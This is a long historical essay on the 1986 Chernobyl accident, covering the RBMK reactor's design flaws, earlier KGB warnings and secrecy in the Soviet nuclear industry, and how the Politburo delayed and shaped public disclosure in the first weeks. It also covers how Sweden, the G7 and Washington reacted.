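# Chernobyl, Soviet openness and the international rules on reporting nuclear accidents

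## What happened at Chernobyl, and how secret was the Soviet nuclear industry?

The Chernobyl nuclear power station stood in northern Ukraine, then a Soviet republic, beside Pripyat, a town the state had built for the plant's workers. Early on 26 April 1986, during a test of the electrical system, an explosion destroyed Unit 4, the newest of its four reactors. Thirty-one plant workers and firemen died soon afterwards, most of them from acute radiation sickness (Rappler, 2021). Researchers still dispute how many people the fallout killed later. Radioactive material drifted over much of Europe, but the Soviet government was slow to inform its citizens and neighbours, and told them only part of what it knew. Within five months, states had adopted two treaties on nuclear accidents. Within a few years, Soviet newspapers were openly discussing the state's failures and foreign arms inspectors were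 visiting Soviet bases. Historians disagree about how much Chernobyl caused these changes.

### The reactor and the test

Chernobyl's reactors were RBMKs, a Soviet design. In a power reactor, uranium atoms split and release heat and neutrons, and the neutrons split more atoms. Neutrons do this more readily if a material called a moderator slows them down. The RBMK used graphite as the moderator and ordinary water as the coolant. The water boiled as it flowed up through more than 1,600 tubes containing the fuel, and the steam drove turbines. No other power reactors combine graphite and water in this way, according to the World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors*, an industry guide.

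Combining water cooling with graphite was hazardous because water also absorbs some neutrons. When water in the tubes turned to steam, it absorbed fewer neutrons, while the graphite kept slowing the rest. The reaction sped up, which made more steam. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient, where "voids" are steam bubbles. In the water-moderated reactors common in the West, the water is what slows the neutrons, so the reaction dies down when water is lost. At normal power, other effects kept the RBMK stable, but they could fail to do so when the fuel was partly used and few control rods were in the core.

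The control rods, which operators lower into a reactor to absorb neutrons and slow the reaction, also had a fault. Most RBMK rods had a length of graphite hanging beneath them, with 1.25 metres of water below the graphite when the rod was fully raised. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core, and the reaction there briefly grew stronger. An emergency shutdown could therefore begin by raising the power. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

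Engineers hoped the test would show that a turbine still spinning under its own momentum could power the plant's cooling pumps if outside electricity was lost. The pumps must keep water moving through the core during the few seconds before diesel generators start. Earlier trials at the plant had failed because the voltage fell too quickly, according to Soviet experts at a meeting covered in the American Nuclear Society's *Chernobyl special report* (1986).

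The fullest official reconstruction of the night is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear body in Vienna. The operators had run the reactor at half power for about eleven hours, which the test plan did not foresee, while xenon, a by-product that soaks up neutrons, built up in the core. At 12:28 a.m., as they reduced power further, the reactor's output collapsed to 30 megawatts of heat instead of the planned 700. They got it back to 200 by pulling out almost all the control rods, and decided to go ahead with the test at that level. The computer that calculated how much control they had left was about 50 metres from their desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure. They seem not to have known that having so few rods in the core also strengthened the steam effect.

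At 1:23 a.m. the operators shut off the turbine. The four pumps it was powering slowed, so less water reached the core and more of it boiled. The operators triggered an emergency shutdown, and the control rods began to descend. Power surged and fuel channels burst. The space around the core could withstand the steam from two broken channels but not from many. The pressure lifted the 2,000-tonne cover plate and severed the remaining channels.

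The IAEA's advisers wrote that nobody knows for certain what started the surge, and that the rods were "probably a decisive contributory factor". In 1986 they had largely accepted the Soviet delegation's account, which blamed the operators and left out the fault in the rods. By 1992 they put much more weight on the design, though they still thought the staff were badly wrong to change the test on the spot.

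The wreck gave off radioactive gas and dust for about ten days, while the wind shifted. The wind carried the first smoke north-northwest towards Belarus, according to Zerkalo's *The Two Realities*. *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2020), a document collection edited by Svetlana Savranskaya, recounts that radioactive dust travelled 900 miles to Sweden within about a day. Radioactive water from the plant's cooling pond also reached the reservoir above Kyiv a day after the explosion, and the city itself on 30 April, according to a secret report that the journalist Adam Higginbotham cites in *An Explosion Occurred in Power Unit No. 4*.

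### Who ran the industry, and what it hid

The Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which also made Soviet nuclear weapons and had a deliberately bland name, was responsible for the reactor's design and fuel. The Ministry of Power ran the plants. Until 1984, by which time all four Chernobyl units were finished, the state committee that supervised nuclear safety was a division of the ministry that designed the reactors.

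These details come from a Soviet commission's 1991 report, which the IAEA reprinted. According to the report, planners compared three reactor types for Chernobyl and rated the RBMK worst on engineering and cost. The ministries first chose a gas-cooled design, then switched to the RBMK in 1969 because its equipment was easier to obtain. The design broke safety rules in force at the time, but the plant's safety report listed no violations, so nobody worked out measures to compensate for them.

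Information about safety problems was poorly shared even among people cleared to receive it. An accident at the Leningrad plant in 1975 had exposed weaknesses in the RBMK, but the staff at Chernobyl never learned what had caused it. In 1983 engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania noticed that lowering the control rods could raise the power. Secrecy was only part of the problem in this case. The chief designer wrote to the other RBMK plants and promised changes, but he did not make them, and apparently people forgot the matter. In July 1986 Boris Shcherbina, the deputy prime minister who led the Chernobyl inquiry, reported to the Politburo, the small committee of Communist Party leaders that governed the country. He said Soviet power plants had made 1,042 emergency shutdowns in the five years to 1985, 381 of them at stations with RBMK reactors. Savranskaya published the record of that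 session in English.

The public heard almost nothing of this. A state office known as Glavlit vetted newspapers, books and broadcasts before they appeared, and it kept out subjects including serious industrial accidents. Moscow had still not acknowledged the 1957 explosion of a nuclear waste tank near Kyshtym, in the Urals. The secrecy continued after the accident. In July 1986 the KGB, the Soviet security service, circulated a list of 26 Chernobyl topics with a classification level for each. Higginbotham reports that the first item was information on the true reasons for the explosion.

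### The KGB's warnings

The KGB also had 17 agents and 58 informants at the plant itself during construction, according to LB.ua's *Purely Soviet (self-)destruction* (2026), an article based on the Ukrainian security service's archive. Their task was to find saboteurs and unreliable workers, but much of what they reported concerned poor concrete and welding. Volodymyr Tykhyy, in *From Archives of VUChK-GPU-NKVD-KGB*, a summary of 121 of the files, considers the reports fairly reliable because the KGB answered to neither the nuclear industry nor the army and could check one source against another. He cautions, however, that the security service chose which papers to release.

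In February 1979 Yuri Andropov, who was head of the KGB and would lead the country three years later, wrote to the party's Central Committee about Unit 2, then under construction. In *Shortcomings in the Construction of the Chernobyl AEhS* (1979), he described columns up to 100 millimetres out of line and wall panels up to 150 millimetres out. A construction manager had ordered his men to fill in earth over damaged waterproofing. Andropov warned that groundwater might get in and radioactive contamination might escape. He said he was reporting this for information and did not request any action.

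Somebody read the letter. *List of Reports about the Chernobyl Atomic Energy Station* (1986), in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, has an entry for a report that a Central Committee department wrote on the same faults one month later. It is harder to tell whether anything changed on the building site.

More warnings followed. In October 1981 the Kyiv KGB counted 29 emergency shutdowns at the plant since 1977. It blamed staff for eight and technical faults for the rest. In May 1983 A. I. Samoilov, a KGB officer in Moscow, wrote in *Information about Several Problems in the Use of Atomic Energy Stations* that Leningrad, Kursk and Chernobyl were the country's most dangerous plants to keep operating, because it was not practical to build a protective shell around an RBMK reactor. In March 1984 the Kyiv office received a report, published in the Wilson Center's *28 Newly Translated Documents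 on Chernobyl, 1973-1991* (2019), that load-bearing concrete was disintegrating at Units 3 and 4. That August the KGB formally told the plant's managers that a break in a large pipe could contaminate the area. Tykhyy records that they had not taken the necessary steps by October.

When Ukraine's security service released a batch of such files in 2021, the Ukrainian authorities said that the Soviet Union had known the plant was dangerous. That is fair, but Andropov and Samoilov did not mention the fault in the control rods, which probably did most to destroy Unit 4. Andropov was worried about Unit 2, and Samoilov about Units 1 and 2. They feared leaks, burst pipes and the lack of a containment shell. The chief designer did tell the plants that ran RBMKs about the control rod fault, but the rods stayed as they were.

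### The release of 1982

The best-documented case of concealment at Chernobyl before 1986 began on 9 September 1982. Staff were restarting Unit 1 after repairs when, at 20 per cent power, one of its 1,640 channels burst. The next day Major General Vakulenko, head of the Kyiv KGB, informed Moscow that the accident had not heavily contaminated the plant's rooms and that repairs would take five days (*Report of KGB's Governance about the Emergency Stop of Chernobyl Nuclear Power*, 1982).

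According to later files that Tykhyy cites, the estimate for repairs rose to ten days on 13 September. The plant's director, Viktor Bryukhanov (who still held the post in 1986), and his chief engineer assured the KGB that the fuel's metal casing was intact and that there had therefore been no contamination. A day later the KGB reported high radiation inside and around the building, and radioactive particles escaping through the ventilation stack.

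Two teams of scientists then disagreed about how serious the contamination was. The nuclear industry's own commission found contamination as far as 14 kilometres from the plant in one direction, but concluded that by late October levels were normal for a working station and that residents needed no protective measures. A group from the Ukrainian Academy of Sciences found "hot particles", specks of intensely radioactive material, near the village of Chistogalovka, five kilometres from the plant. The particles' activity was hundreds of times the permitted level, and the group thought they could cause serious or even fatal harm.

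The head of the KGB in Ukraine received both findings. On 5 November a similar report, marked top secret and personal, reached Volodymyr Shcherbytsky, the leader of Ukraine's Communist Party. It added that the situation around the plant was normal and that the KGB had found no panic or rumours. The state kept the accident classified.

Ukraine's leader had a fairly full picture of the accident within two months, while the public had none. But the first reports to reach Moscow were wrong, and the early reassurance came from the plant's managers. A government relying on such reports would have been misinformed at first even if it had meant to be frank.

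### Glasnost, the main actors and the IAEA

Mikhail Gorbachev became leader of the Soviet Union in March 1985, as General Secretary of the Communist Party. One of his slogans was *glasnost*, usually translated as "openness", although "publicity" is closer to what officials meant at the time. At the party congress of February 1986, two months before the accident, he called for more glasnost, with party and state bodies telling people more about their work and the press writing more frankly about waste, corruption and poor management. He hoped this would make the system work better. Glasnost did not give anyone a right to information. The party still decided how far criticism could go, and censorship continued.

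Nikolai Ryzhkov, the prime minister, ran the Politburo group that handled the disaster from Moscow, while Shcherbina took charge at the site. Valery Legasov, first deputy director of the Kurchatov Institute of Atomic Energy, helped lead the scientific inquiry. In August 1986 he presented the official Soviet account to foreign experts in Vienna. Nuclear Engineering International notes that this account emphasised human error. Legasov's institute had been scientific adviser on the RBMK, so it shared responsibility for the reactor whose failure he was explaining.

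His hosts in Vienna were the IAEA and its director general, Hans Blix, a lawyer who had been Sweden's foreign minister. The agency had existed since 1957, and the Soviet Union was a member. Its statute charged it with spreading the benefits of atomic energy, and its inspectors checked that countries that had promised not to build nuclear weapons were not diverting material to make them. Each state remained responsible for the safety of its own reactors. The IAEA could publish safety standards and advice, but it had no power to inspect a Soviet power station for safety or to demand information about an accident there.

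In April 1986 no worldwide treaty obliged a government to warn others that radioactive material was heading towards them. The IAEA had issued guidelines on reporting accidents that might affect other countries, but these were not binding. Some neighbouring states had made agreements with each other.

Accounts of Chernobyl tend to run together four things that a government can do separately: tell its own citizens what has happened, tell foreign governments, accept a treaty that makes reporting a legal duty, and admit foreign officials to check that it is keeping an agreement, known as on-site inspection. Soviet practice on the first two soon diverged. In November 1988 the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov wrote to Gorbachev to complain that people abroad knew more about the disaster than Soviet citizens did; Savranskaya's collection includes the letter. A government that has accepted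 a treaty may still fail to report an accident. On-site inspection asks far more of a secretive state than reporting does, because foreign officials no longer have to take its word.

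## Who knew what in the first 18 days, and when was the public told?

Gorbachev heard about the explosion within about four hours, but the Soviet public was not told for almost 67 hours. The television notice took 14 seconds to read, and Gorbachev did not speak publicly about the accident until 14 May. Secret papers that emerged during and after the Soviet collapse show much of what the leaders knew in the meantime. Times are in Moscow time, which Chernobyl also used and which was two hours ahead of Sweden.

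### The first reports, 26 April

During the night an official telephoned Vladimir Dolgikh, the party secretary in charge of heavy industry and energy, with Bryukhanov's report from the plant. Bryukhanov had said that there were victims of an explosion and fire in Unit 4, but that the fire was out and the reactor seemed undamaged. Dolgikh told Gorbachev and Ryzhkov, who set up a commission under Shcherbina. Vitaly Vorotnikov, a Politburo member who heard this from Dolgikh, gives the account in *From the Diary of Vitaly I Vorotnikov* (1986). In *The Chernobyl Cover-Up* (2018), the historian Serhii Plokhy puts the call to Gorbachev at about 5 a.m.

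The Energy Ministry's first written report, *Concerning the accident at unit Nº 4 of the Chernobyl AEhS*, was no better. In it, the first deputy minister, A. N. Makukhin (1986), wrote that the explosion had brought down the roof and some wall panels, that the fire was out by 3:30 a.m. and that staff were taking steps to cool the reactor core. He added that health officials saw no need for special measures such as evacuating the town. "Gorbachev" is handwritten at the top of the surviving copy. Later that morning Bryukhanov signed his own report, and Higginbotham found that it greatly understated the radiation around the station.

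So the leaders were at first misinformed about the state of the reactor. But Makukhin also reported that nine operators and 25 firemen were in hospital after an explosion at a nuclear power station. This was more than the public would learn on Monday night.

The evidence indicates that the full Politburo first discussed the accident on Monday 28 April, two days after the explosion. Gorbachev wrote in The Japan Times in 2006 that it met on the morning of the explosion and then organised the commission. But Vorotnikov, who would have been entitled to attend, mentions no meeting that day, and Plokhy writes that Gorbachev saw no need to wake his colleagues or call an emergency session over the weekend. Dolgikh began Monday's meeting by explaining that there had been an explosion on the 26th, which would have been odd if the Politburo had already met about it. Savranskaya also describes Monday's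 session as the full Politburo's first discussion of the accident.

The commission was formed on 26 April, and Gorbachev may have confused its formation with the first Politburo meeting. In *Chernobyl's Dirty Secrets*, the journalist Alla Yaroshinskaya (2011) dated that meeting too late, to 29 April, when a smaller Politburo group on Chernobyl began work.

### The evacuation of Pripyat, 26 and 27 April

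Shcherbina was in Siberia when the reactor exploded and did not reach Pripyat until about 8 p.m. By then, Plokhy writes, no local official had dared to say that the reactor was destroyed. Police in gas masks were on the streets and schools had given children iodine tablets, but nobody had told residents what was wrong. The intercity telephone lines had been cut, and plant workers had been ordered not to tell friends or relatives what had happened.

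The commission argued about evacuation until nearly midnight. Rules from 1963 did not require it until people had accumulated a dose of 75 roentgens. The experts estimated that residents might be receiving about 4.5 roentgens a day, so under the rules they could have stayed for more than two weeks. The commission's senior medical officer did not want to be responsible for ordering people out. Shcherbina came to favor evacuation, but two party secretaries refused to approve it. He then telephoned Ryzhkov, who approved it.

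According to Higginbotham, the Ukrainian government had already secretly ordered preparations at 8 p.m. for an evacuation with 1,125 buses. Vorotnikov noted that early in the night of the 27th, Moscow learned that the reactor was damaged after all and that radioactivity was rising sharply.

Shortly after 1 p.m. on 27 April, local radio announced a temporary evacuation of Pripyat, citing "unfavorable radiation conditions". The buses loaded from 2 p.m., and the town was nearly empty by 4:30. In an official Ukrainian report, *Some First-Priority Questions in Connection with the Situation*, Andrei Serdyuk (1986) counted 27,500 people taken to two nearby districts and about 20,000 who had left separately. The rest of the country heard nothing about the accident for more than a day after the evacuation.

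### The Politburo meeting of 28 April

A nearly verbatim record of Monday's meeting survives. Rudolf Pikhoia, a former head of Russia's state archives, published it in 2000, and an English translation is available as the National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo* (1986). (The National Security Archive is a research institute in Washington, despite its name.)

Dolgikh told the members that Unit 4 was lost and would have to be buried. The radiation level at 9 that morning had been 1,000 roentgens near the reactor and 230 milliroentgens in the town. One hundred and thirty people with radiation poisoning had been flown to Moscow. Ryzhkov said that the information on Saturday had been "more or less calm", and that the situation turned out to be worse only after Shcherbina and the energy minister flew to the site. He also said the radioactive cloud had reached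 Vilnius, the capital of Lithuania, the day before.

Some of what they heard was wrong or doubtful. Dolgikh passed on a theory that hydrogen had exploded in a tank below the reactor, but stressed that it was unproven. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, said the cloud was moving south and west, when it was also over Scandinavia.

Then Gorbachev asked what they should do about the information. Dolgikh replied that they must finish containing the source of the radiation, which sounds like an argument for waiting. Gorbachev disagreed and said they should quickly put out a statement that there had been an explosion and that the authorities were dealing with the consequences. Yegor Ligachev, Gorbachev's deputy in the party, was also against delay. Alexander Yakovlev, who oversaw propaganda, said the sooner the better, and Viktor Chebrikov, the head of the KGB, agreed.

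Only Anatoly Dobrynin, who had just come home after 24 years as ambassador in Washington, gave a reason to hurry. He said the Americans would notice the explosion and the cloud anyway. Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, wanted the statement worded to avoid "excessive anxiety or panic". He also suggested sending special information to "our friends", the allied countries that bought Soviet nuclear equipment. Gorbachev answered that they should inform the Soviet public first.

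This record suggests that the leadership was not united in wanting to keep the accident secret. But nobody asked why two days had passed without an announcement or proposed warning the countries downwind. Chebrikov said that the population was calm, and then that only a small circle of people knew about the accident. Those present agreed to prepare and publish a press announcement, but set no deadline and gave no instructions about its content.

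### Forsmark, and which came first

That same morning, at the Forsmark nuclear plant north of Stockholm, a routine check found radioactive material on the soles of an engineer's shoes. Laka, a Dutch documentation centre on nuclear energy, puts the first alarm at 9 a.m. Moscow time. Staff assumed one of their own reactors was leaking. At 12:30, local radio reported a suspected leak, and half an hour later managers ordered everyone out except essential workers. About 700 people drove to a sports hall to have their radiation levels checked.

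The Swedish authorities quickly worked out the true source. According to the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986), the institute learned of the alarm at about noon Moscow time. Just after 2 p.m., a defence laboratory that normally watched for nuclear weapons tests analysed an air filter from Stockholm. The mixture of radioactive substances showed that the source was a reactor accident. The weather service calculated that the air had come over Latvia or Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine. Five Soviet nuclear sites, including Chernobyl, lay on possible routes. The laboratory reported this to the institute at about 3 p.m.

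The Politburo almost certainly met before the Swedish inquiries arrived. Sweden could hardly have put questions to Moscow before mid-afternoon. The Politburo record gives no starting time, but the latest measurement anyone quoted was from 9 a.m., and a meeting held towards evening would probably have had a newer one. Nobody mentioned Sweden, and Dobrynin, who was still predicting that foreigners would notice, had the Americans in mind.

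Ukrinform's *Chornobyl* (2026), an article by Ukraine's state news agency, says Moscow admitted the accident only after Sweden threatened to take the matter to the IAEA. This may be true of the broadcast, but it cannot be true of the decision to make an announcement if the Politburo had already made that decision. It is unknown how long the announcement would have taken without the Swedish questions, since the resolution set no deadline and Dolgikh, for one, seemed ready to wait. Foreign detectors mattered in any case, because Dobrynin expected them to make silence pointless.

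### From the first notice to Gorbachev's speech

Radio Moscow broadcast a notice from the state news agency TASS at 8 p.m. on 28 April, and the television news carried it later that evening. TASS said that there had been an accident at the Chernobyl power station and one reactor was damaged. It said the authorities were dealing with the consequences, helping the injured and setting up a commission. The English text is in RFE/RL's *Breaking The News*.

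A few hours earlier, Gorbachev had asked for the notice to say that there had been an explosion, but the published text left out that word. It also omitted the date of the accident, the evacuation of Pripyat and any mention of radiation, which Pripyat's own radio had reported the day before. It is unclear who shortened the text. The next morning, nearly all Ukrainian newspapers printed three lines about the accident, beneath the sports news.

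On Tuesday 29 April the leaders met again at 10:30 a.m. and heard a much grimmer report. Vorotnikov (1986) wrote in *Politburo Session Notes from the Diary of Vitaly I Vorotnikov* that the situation was catastrophic, with the reactor practically destroyed, its fuel getting hotter and radiation extremely high. The head of the Academy of Sciences warned that melting fuel might reach the water beneath the reactor and cause another explosion.

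That evening the television news gave a fuller statement, summarised in an American embassy cable in the Reagan Library's *Nuclear Accident* (1986). It said that two people had died, part of the reactor building had been destroyed, and the authorities had evacuated the plant's settlement and three other places. It also said that radiation levels had "stabilized". Another cable from the same day records that the Swedish ambassador had submitted a long list of technical questions and received no answers.

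Tuesday evening's public statement used the word "stabilized," which contradicted what the Politburo had heard that morning and was false on the point that mattered most to people living nearby. On Monday the leaders could plead that they did not yet understand the accident, but by Tuesday evening they understood it too well for the statement to be an innocent mistake.

On 30 April the government announced that 197 people had been hospitalised and 49 of them discharged, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit 197 Injuries, Claim Crisis Is Controlled*. Serdyuk's secret report of 29 April had listed 144 people with radiation sickness in Moscow and another 270 in Ukrainian hospitals with possible symptoms. The public figure may have covered only the patients in Moscow, since the 148 people still in hospital would roughly match Serdyuk's 144. If so, the government gave a real count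 but left out most of the patients in Ukraine.

The May Day parade in Kyiv went ahead the next morning. Plokhy writes that the party leadership in Moscow refused to cancel it although radiation in the city was rising. *Accident and immediate consequences*, by the anti-nuclear group WISE, is the handiest chronology of the days that followed, but it contains some errors (it puts Legasov in charge of Shcherbina's commission), so its details deserve some caution. By its account, the wind had turned towards Kyiv by 1 May, and Minsk held its parade too. Kyiv radio did not advise people to stay indoors as much as possible and avoid leafy vegetables until 6 May. Poland had decided on 29 April to give iodine tablets to children in its north-east.

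The authorities became more forthcoming on 6 May. *Pravda*, the party newspaper, printed its first long report on the accident. At a press conference in Moscow, Shcherbina admitted that the evacuation had come late and blamed an underestimate of the radiation. Soviet and East European journalists could question him directly, but Western reporters had to submit their questions in writing in advance.

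Gorbachev finally spoke about the accident on television on 14 May. According to the Russian text of the speech, *Выступление М.С.Горбачева по советскому телевидению (Чернобыль)* (Gorbachev, 1986), he called the accident a misfortune that had alarmed the world and said the Politburo had taken the whole response into its own hands. He attacked Western coverage, made proposals on nuclear safety and nuclear testing, and denied any cover-up. In WISE's translation, he said, "The moment we received reliable data we gave it to the Soviet people". He claimed to have sent it abroad as well.

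The word "reliable" makes his statement easier to defend, because the early reports did conflict. But a Soviet reactor designer weakened that defence when he told Western reporters that the commission was at work on the day of the accident, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inquiry Set Up on Day of Blast, Soviet Declares*. By 14 May the leaders had also been receiving daily counts of people in hospital for more than a week, and those counts did not depend on guesswork about the reactor.

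### The secret hospital counts and the raised limits

The counts come from the minutes of the Politburo group that Ryzhkov led. The National Security Archive's *Protocol #1 Session of the CC CPSU Politburo Operational Group* (1986) lists the heads of the KGB and the Interior Ministry among those at its first meeting. Yaroshinskaya obtained the minutes in December 1991, while a member of the Soviet parliament. The parliament's copying office turned her away, so she used a photocopier at the newspaper *Izvestia*. She kept the original of the first protocol and put the copy in her office safe.

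With the earlier reports, her figures give this sequence:

| Date (1986) | People in hospital | Radiation sickness | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 April | 34 | Not stated | Makukhin |
| 29 April | 414 | 144, and 270 with possible symptoms | Serdyuk |
| 30 April | 468, including 79 children | 38 diagnosed so far | Higginbotham, from Ukrainian Health Ministry data |
| 6 May | 3,454 | 367 | Savranskaya |
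| 12 May | 10,198 | 345 with symptoms | Savranskaya |

Officials compiled these figures in different ways. For instance, the low number of diagnoses on 30 April apparently leaves out most of the patients in Moscow.

On 8 May, between the last two counts, the group recorded that the Health Ministry had approved new limits on the public's exposure to radiation. The new limits were ten times the old ones, and could be up to fifty times as high in special cases. In her essay for Savranskaya's collection, Yaroshinskaya writes that the authorities began discharging patients wholesale once more than ten thousand people were in hospital, and that the new limits explain this "miraculous" recovery.

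She is right that the government kept the counts and the limits from the people they concerned, but her explanation of the discharges is less well supported. Between 6 and 12 May the number of people in hospital almost tripled, while the number with radiation sickness fell slightly, so their share dropped from about one patient in nine to one in thirty. The minutes describe the 10,198 patients as under "examination and treatment". Most were probably there for observation, and doctors would have sent many of them home whatever the limits were. The total also kept rising for at least four days after the limits changed.

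Later figures are consistent with this, at least for acute illness. At a closed meeting with Gorbachev in April 1987, Dolgikh reported 28 dead, 65 recovered and 137 still in treatment, or 230 people in all, according to notes in the National Security Archive's *О ходе работ по ликвидации аварии в Чернобыле* ("On the progress of work to clean up after the Chernobyl accident", 1987). This count also comes from a Soviet official, but he had less reason to flatter the government in private. It suggests that some of the 345 never had radiation sickness, and it does not support the idea that doctors hid thousands of cases in May.

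On 21 May a deputy health minister sent Ukraine's health authorities a coded telegram, which Higginbotham found. The deputy minister told them to record "vascular dystonia", a nervous complaint, as the diagnosis for patients who had been exposed to radiation but had no acute radiation sickness, and not to mention radiation. Hospital records from after that date are therefore a poor guide to who had been exposed. The counts of 6 and 12 May are probably more trustworthy because they predate the telegram.

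The counts are even less informative about cancer, which takes years to appear. Plokhy's article gives about 3,000 cases of thyroid cancer in the 1990s among children under 14 in Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, and a World Health Organization figure of 5,000 cancer deaths related to Chernobyl. Many of these people may never have been in hospital in May 1986. Yaroshinskaya's essay quotes a Soviet prosecutor's figures on radiation doses to the thyroid gland, and adds that a dose of 100 rem guarantees cancer. That cannot be right, because by the prosecutor's figures about 27,000 children under seven received more than 100 rem, roughly nine times the number of thyroid cancers that Plokhy gives for all children under 14.

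A government can raise its radiation limits in an emergency without sinister intent. The Swedish radiation institute wrote that normal limits could not automatically apply after an accident, and it accepted five times as much radiation from food in the first couple of years as in the long run. It published its figures and reasoning within four months, while the Soviet authorities classified theirs.

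### Why it took so long

False reports from the plant and the ministries explain much of what went wrong on 26 April. They misled Gorbachev about the reactor and probably delayed the response in Pripyat by most of a day. But the *Pravda* journalist Vladimir Gubarev, in a secret letter to the Central Committee that Savranskaya summarises, wrote that the radiation situation in the town was clear within an hour and that local officials were paralysed without orders from Moscow. Bad reporting also doesn't explain the silence after the night of the 27th, when Moscow knew that the reactor was damaged.

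The evidence of deliberate concealment is strongest for the first day, 26 April, and for the period from 29 April onward. On the first day somebody in Pripyat cut the telephone lines and silenced the workers, though it is not clear that the order came from Moscow. From 29 April the evidence points to the Soviet leaders themselves. They heard that the situation was catastrophic but let the public be told that it was stable, and they kept secret the hospital counts they received, which were in the thousands. The evidence is weaker for 27 and 28 April. According to the Politburo's record, most of those who spoke about an announcement wanted a prompt one, though the statement that came out was evasive.

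Fear of panic was the usual reason for concealment. On 28 April Gromyko raised it as an objection to frank wording, not to speed. The police and the KGB also acted on it. A KGB major in Kyiv reported that his informers were to find out who was spreading "panicked rumors" among foreign students. By 30 April the Interior Ministry's informers in three Ukrainian cities were hearing talk of up to 600 deaths.

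The worry had some basis, since openness does not reassure everyone. Swedish officials repeatedly told people that they did not need iodine pills, but pharmacies still sold more of them. Silence did not keep Kyiv calm, however. On 7 May TASS reported that many residents were trying to leave and that there would be extra trains and flights. By then, residents had heard ten days of rumours and one day of official health advice.

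## How did foreign governments react, and what did Moscow disclose in reply?

Foreign governments wanted the basic facts from Moscow but got very few for the first two weeks, so Western officials and journalists made their own estimates, some of them wildly wrong. In late August, Soviet experts gave a long technical account of the accident at a meeting in Vienna, and the delegates praised its frankness. The account left out the fault in the control rods, which the Politburo had heard about in July.

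### What other governments wanted

Sweden and its neighbours wanted to know what had happened and why nobody had warned them. Diplomats who enquired before the TASS notice of 28 April received curt denials, according to AP's *Experiments Conducted In Turbines Led To Chernobyl Accident* (1986). The Swedish ambassador's list of technical questions went unanswered the next day. Yet that same day, according to UPI (1986), nuclear officials in Sweden and West Germany said that Soviet officials had asked them how to put out an atomic fire. The request suggested that the reactor was still burning, which TASS had not mentioned. Moscow turned down governments' direct offers of help, but it invited Robert Gale, an American bone-marrow specialist, to treat the injured.

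On 12 May the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, suspended imports of fresh food from the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and five Soviet allies. At the end of the month it replaced the ban with limits on radioactive caesium: 370 becquerels per kilogram for milk and baby food, and 600 for other food. (A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second.) These measures protected shoppers and required nothing of Moscow, but they made the accident expensive for the Soviet allies.

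The most prominent demand for information came from the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, at their annual summit in Tokyo. In their statement of 5 May, which Savranskaya summarises, they expressed sympathy, offered aid and asked the Soviet Union to explain the cause so that other countries could avoid such an accident. They also called for stronger IAEA guidelines on sharing information, while work on the treaties was beginning.

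The G7 countries all had nuclear power stations, and the accident was making their voters nervous. Acland (1986) observed in *Chernobyl Nuclear Disaster*, a British Foreign Office note of 8 May, that concern had first centred on the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe but was now shifting to the consequences for domestic nuclear policy and the environment, and to international action.

Washington had similar worries. Jack Matlock handled Soviet affairs on the National Security Council staff. On 7 May, in *National Security Council Jack Matlock Memo on Strategy for US-Soviet Relations*, Matlock (1986) told the national security adviser, John Poindexter, that the Soviet handling of Chernobyl was a "PR fiasco". He expected it to make the Soviets "testy" and advised against exploiting it too much, because that might backfire with the European public and corner Gorbachev in the arms talks. But he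 thought the United States could benefit indirectly, and he wanted it to act quickly before anti-nuclear feeling grew. Much of the memo was about arms control, including a sketch of an American reply to Gorbachev's plan for abolishing nuclear weapons. Matlock was more concerned with public opinion and the next negotiation than with getting the facts of the accident out of Moscow.

### Two dead or two thousand?

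American officials had little information. The CIA learned of the accident only on 28 April, first from Sweden and then from the Soviet announcement, according to a memo in Savranskaya's second volume. The Harvard Crimson's *Soviet Nuclear Reactor Burns* reported that Kenneth Adelman, the head of the US arms control agency, told Congress that Moscow's claim of two deaths was "frankly preposterous". A secret US memo also called the claim "preposterous" and attributed that view to the entire intelligence community. The memo's guess was that about 100 people had been close to the reactor, partly because images showed fire engines and other personnel there. But the fire crews had arrived after the explosion, the night shift was small, and the Soviet figure was correct for the first day.

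News organisations reported much higher casualty figures. UPI passed on an unconfirmed report of more than 2,000 dead, and an editor later added that nobody had ever confirmed it. The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour, an American television programme, gave UPI's number as 2,100. The editor of a Ukrainian-American weekly told the Los Angeles Times that callers from Ukraine were speaking of 15,000 casualties, and that one had heard that 15,000 people were dead and buried at a nuclear waste site. The secret Soviet count for 30 April was 468 people in hospital.

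Other Western reports understated the accident's effects. UPI's contact in Kyiv thought 10,000 to 15,000 people had been evacuated, when about 47,500 had already left Pripyat. Not everyone in Washington believed the high death tolls. Senator Patrick Leahy said after a CIA briefing that he had seen no sign of huge numbers of dead. The toll "could be two, 12 or two dozen", he told reporters, according to the Asbury Park Press.

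Soviet secrecy explains much of the mistaken reporting. Reporters could not visit the site, and officials would not answer questions, so a telephone call from Kyiv became front-page news. But the mistakes helped Moscow, because officials could point to the false report of 2,000 deaths instead of discussing why their government had waited nearly three days to announce the accident.

### Moscow's first replies

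Soviet officials presented the foreign coverage as a hostile campaign. JPRS's *Aftermath of Chernobyl Nuclear Power Plant Accident* (1987), an American collection of translated Soviet press reports, includes a *Pravda* article of 10 May headed "Poland Ignores Western Scare Stories". Yaroshinskaya's essay in Savranskaya's collection quotes an instruction to step up propaganda exposing the "false fabrications" of Western news and intelligence agencies. Gorbachev also presented the coverage as a hostile campaign when he spoke on television on 14 May.

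Valentin Falin, a former Soviet ambassador to West Germany, admitted to the German magazine *Der Spiegel* that the Kremlin had been slow to inform the world, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Radiation Falls, Reactor Cooler, Soviets Declare*. He told this to a foreign audience at least three days before Gorbachev told the Soviet public that there had been no cover-up.

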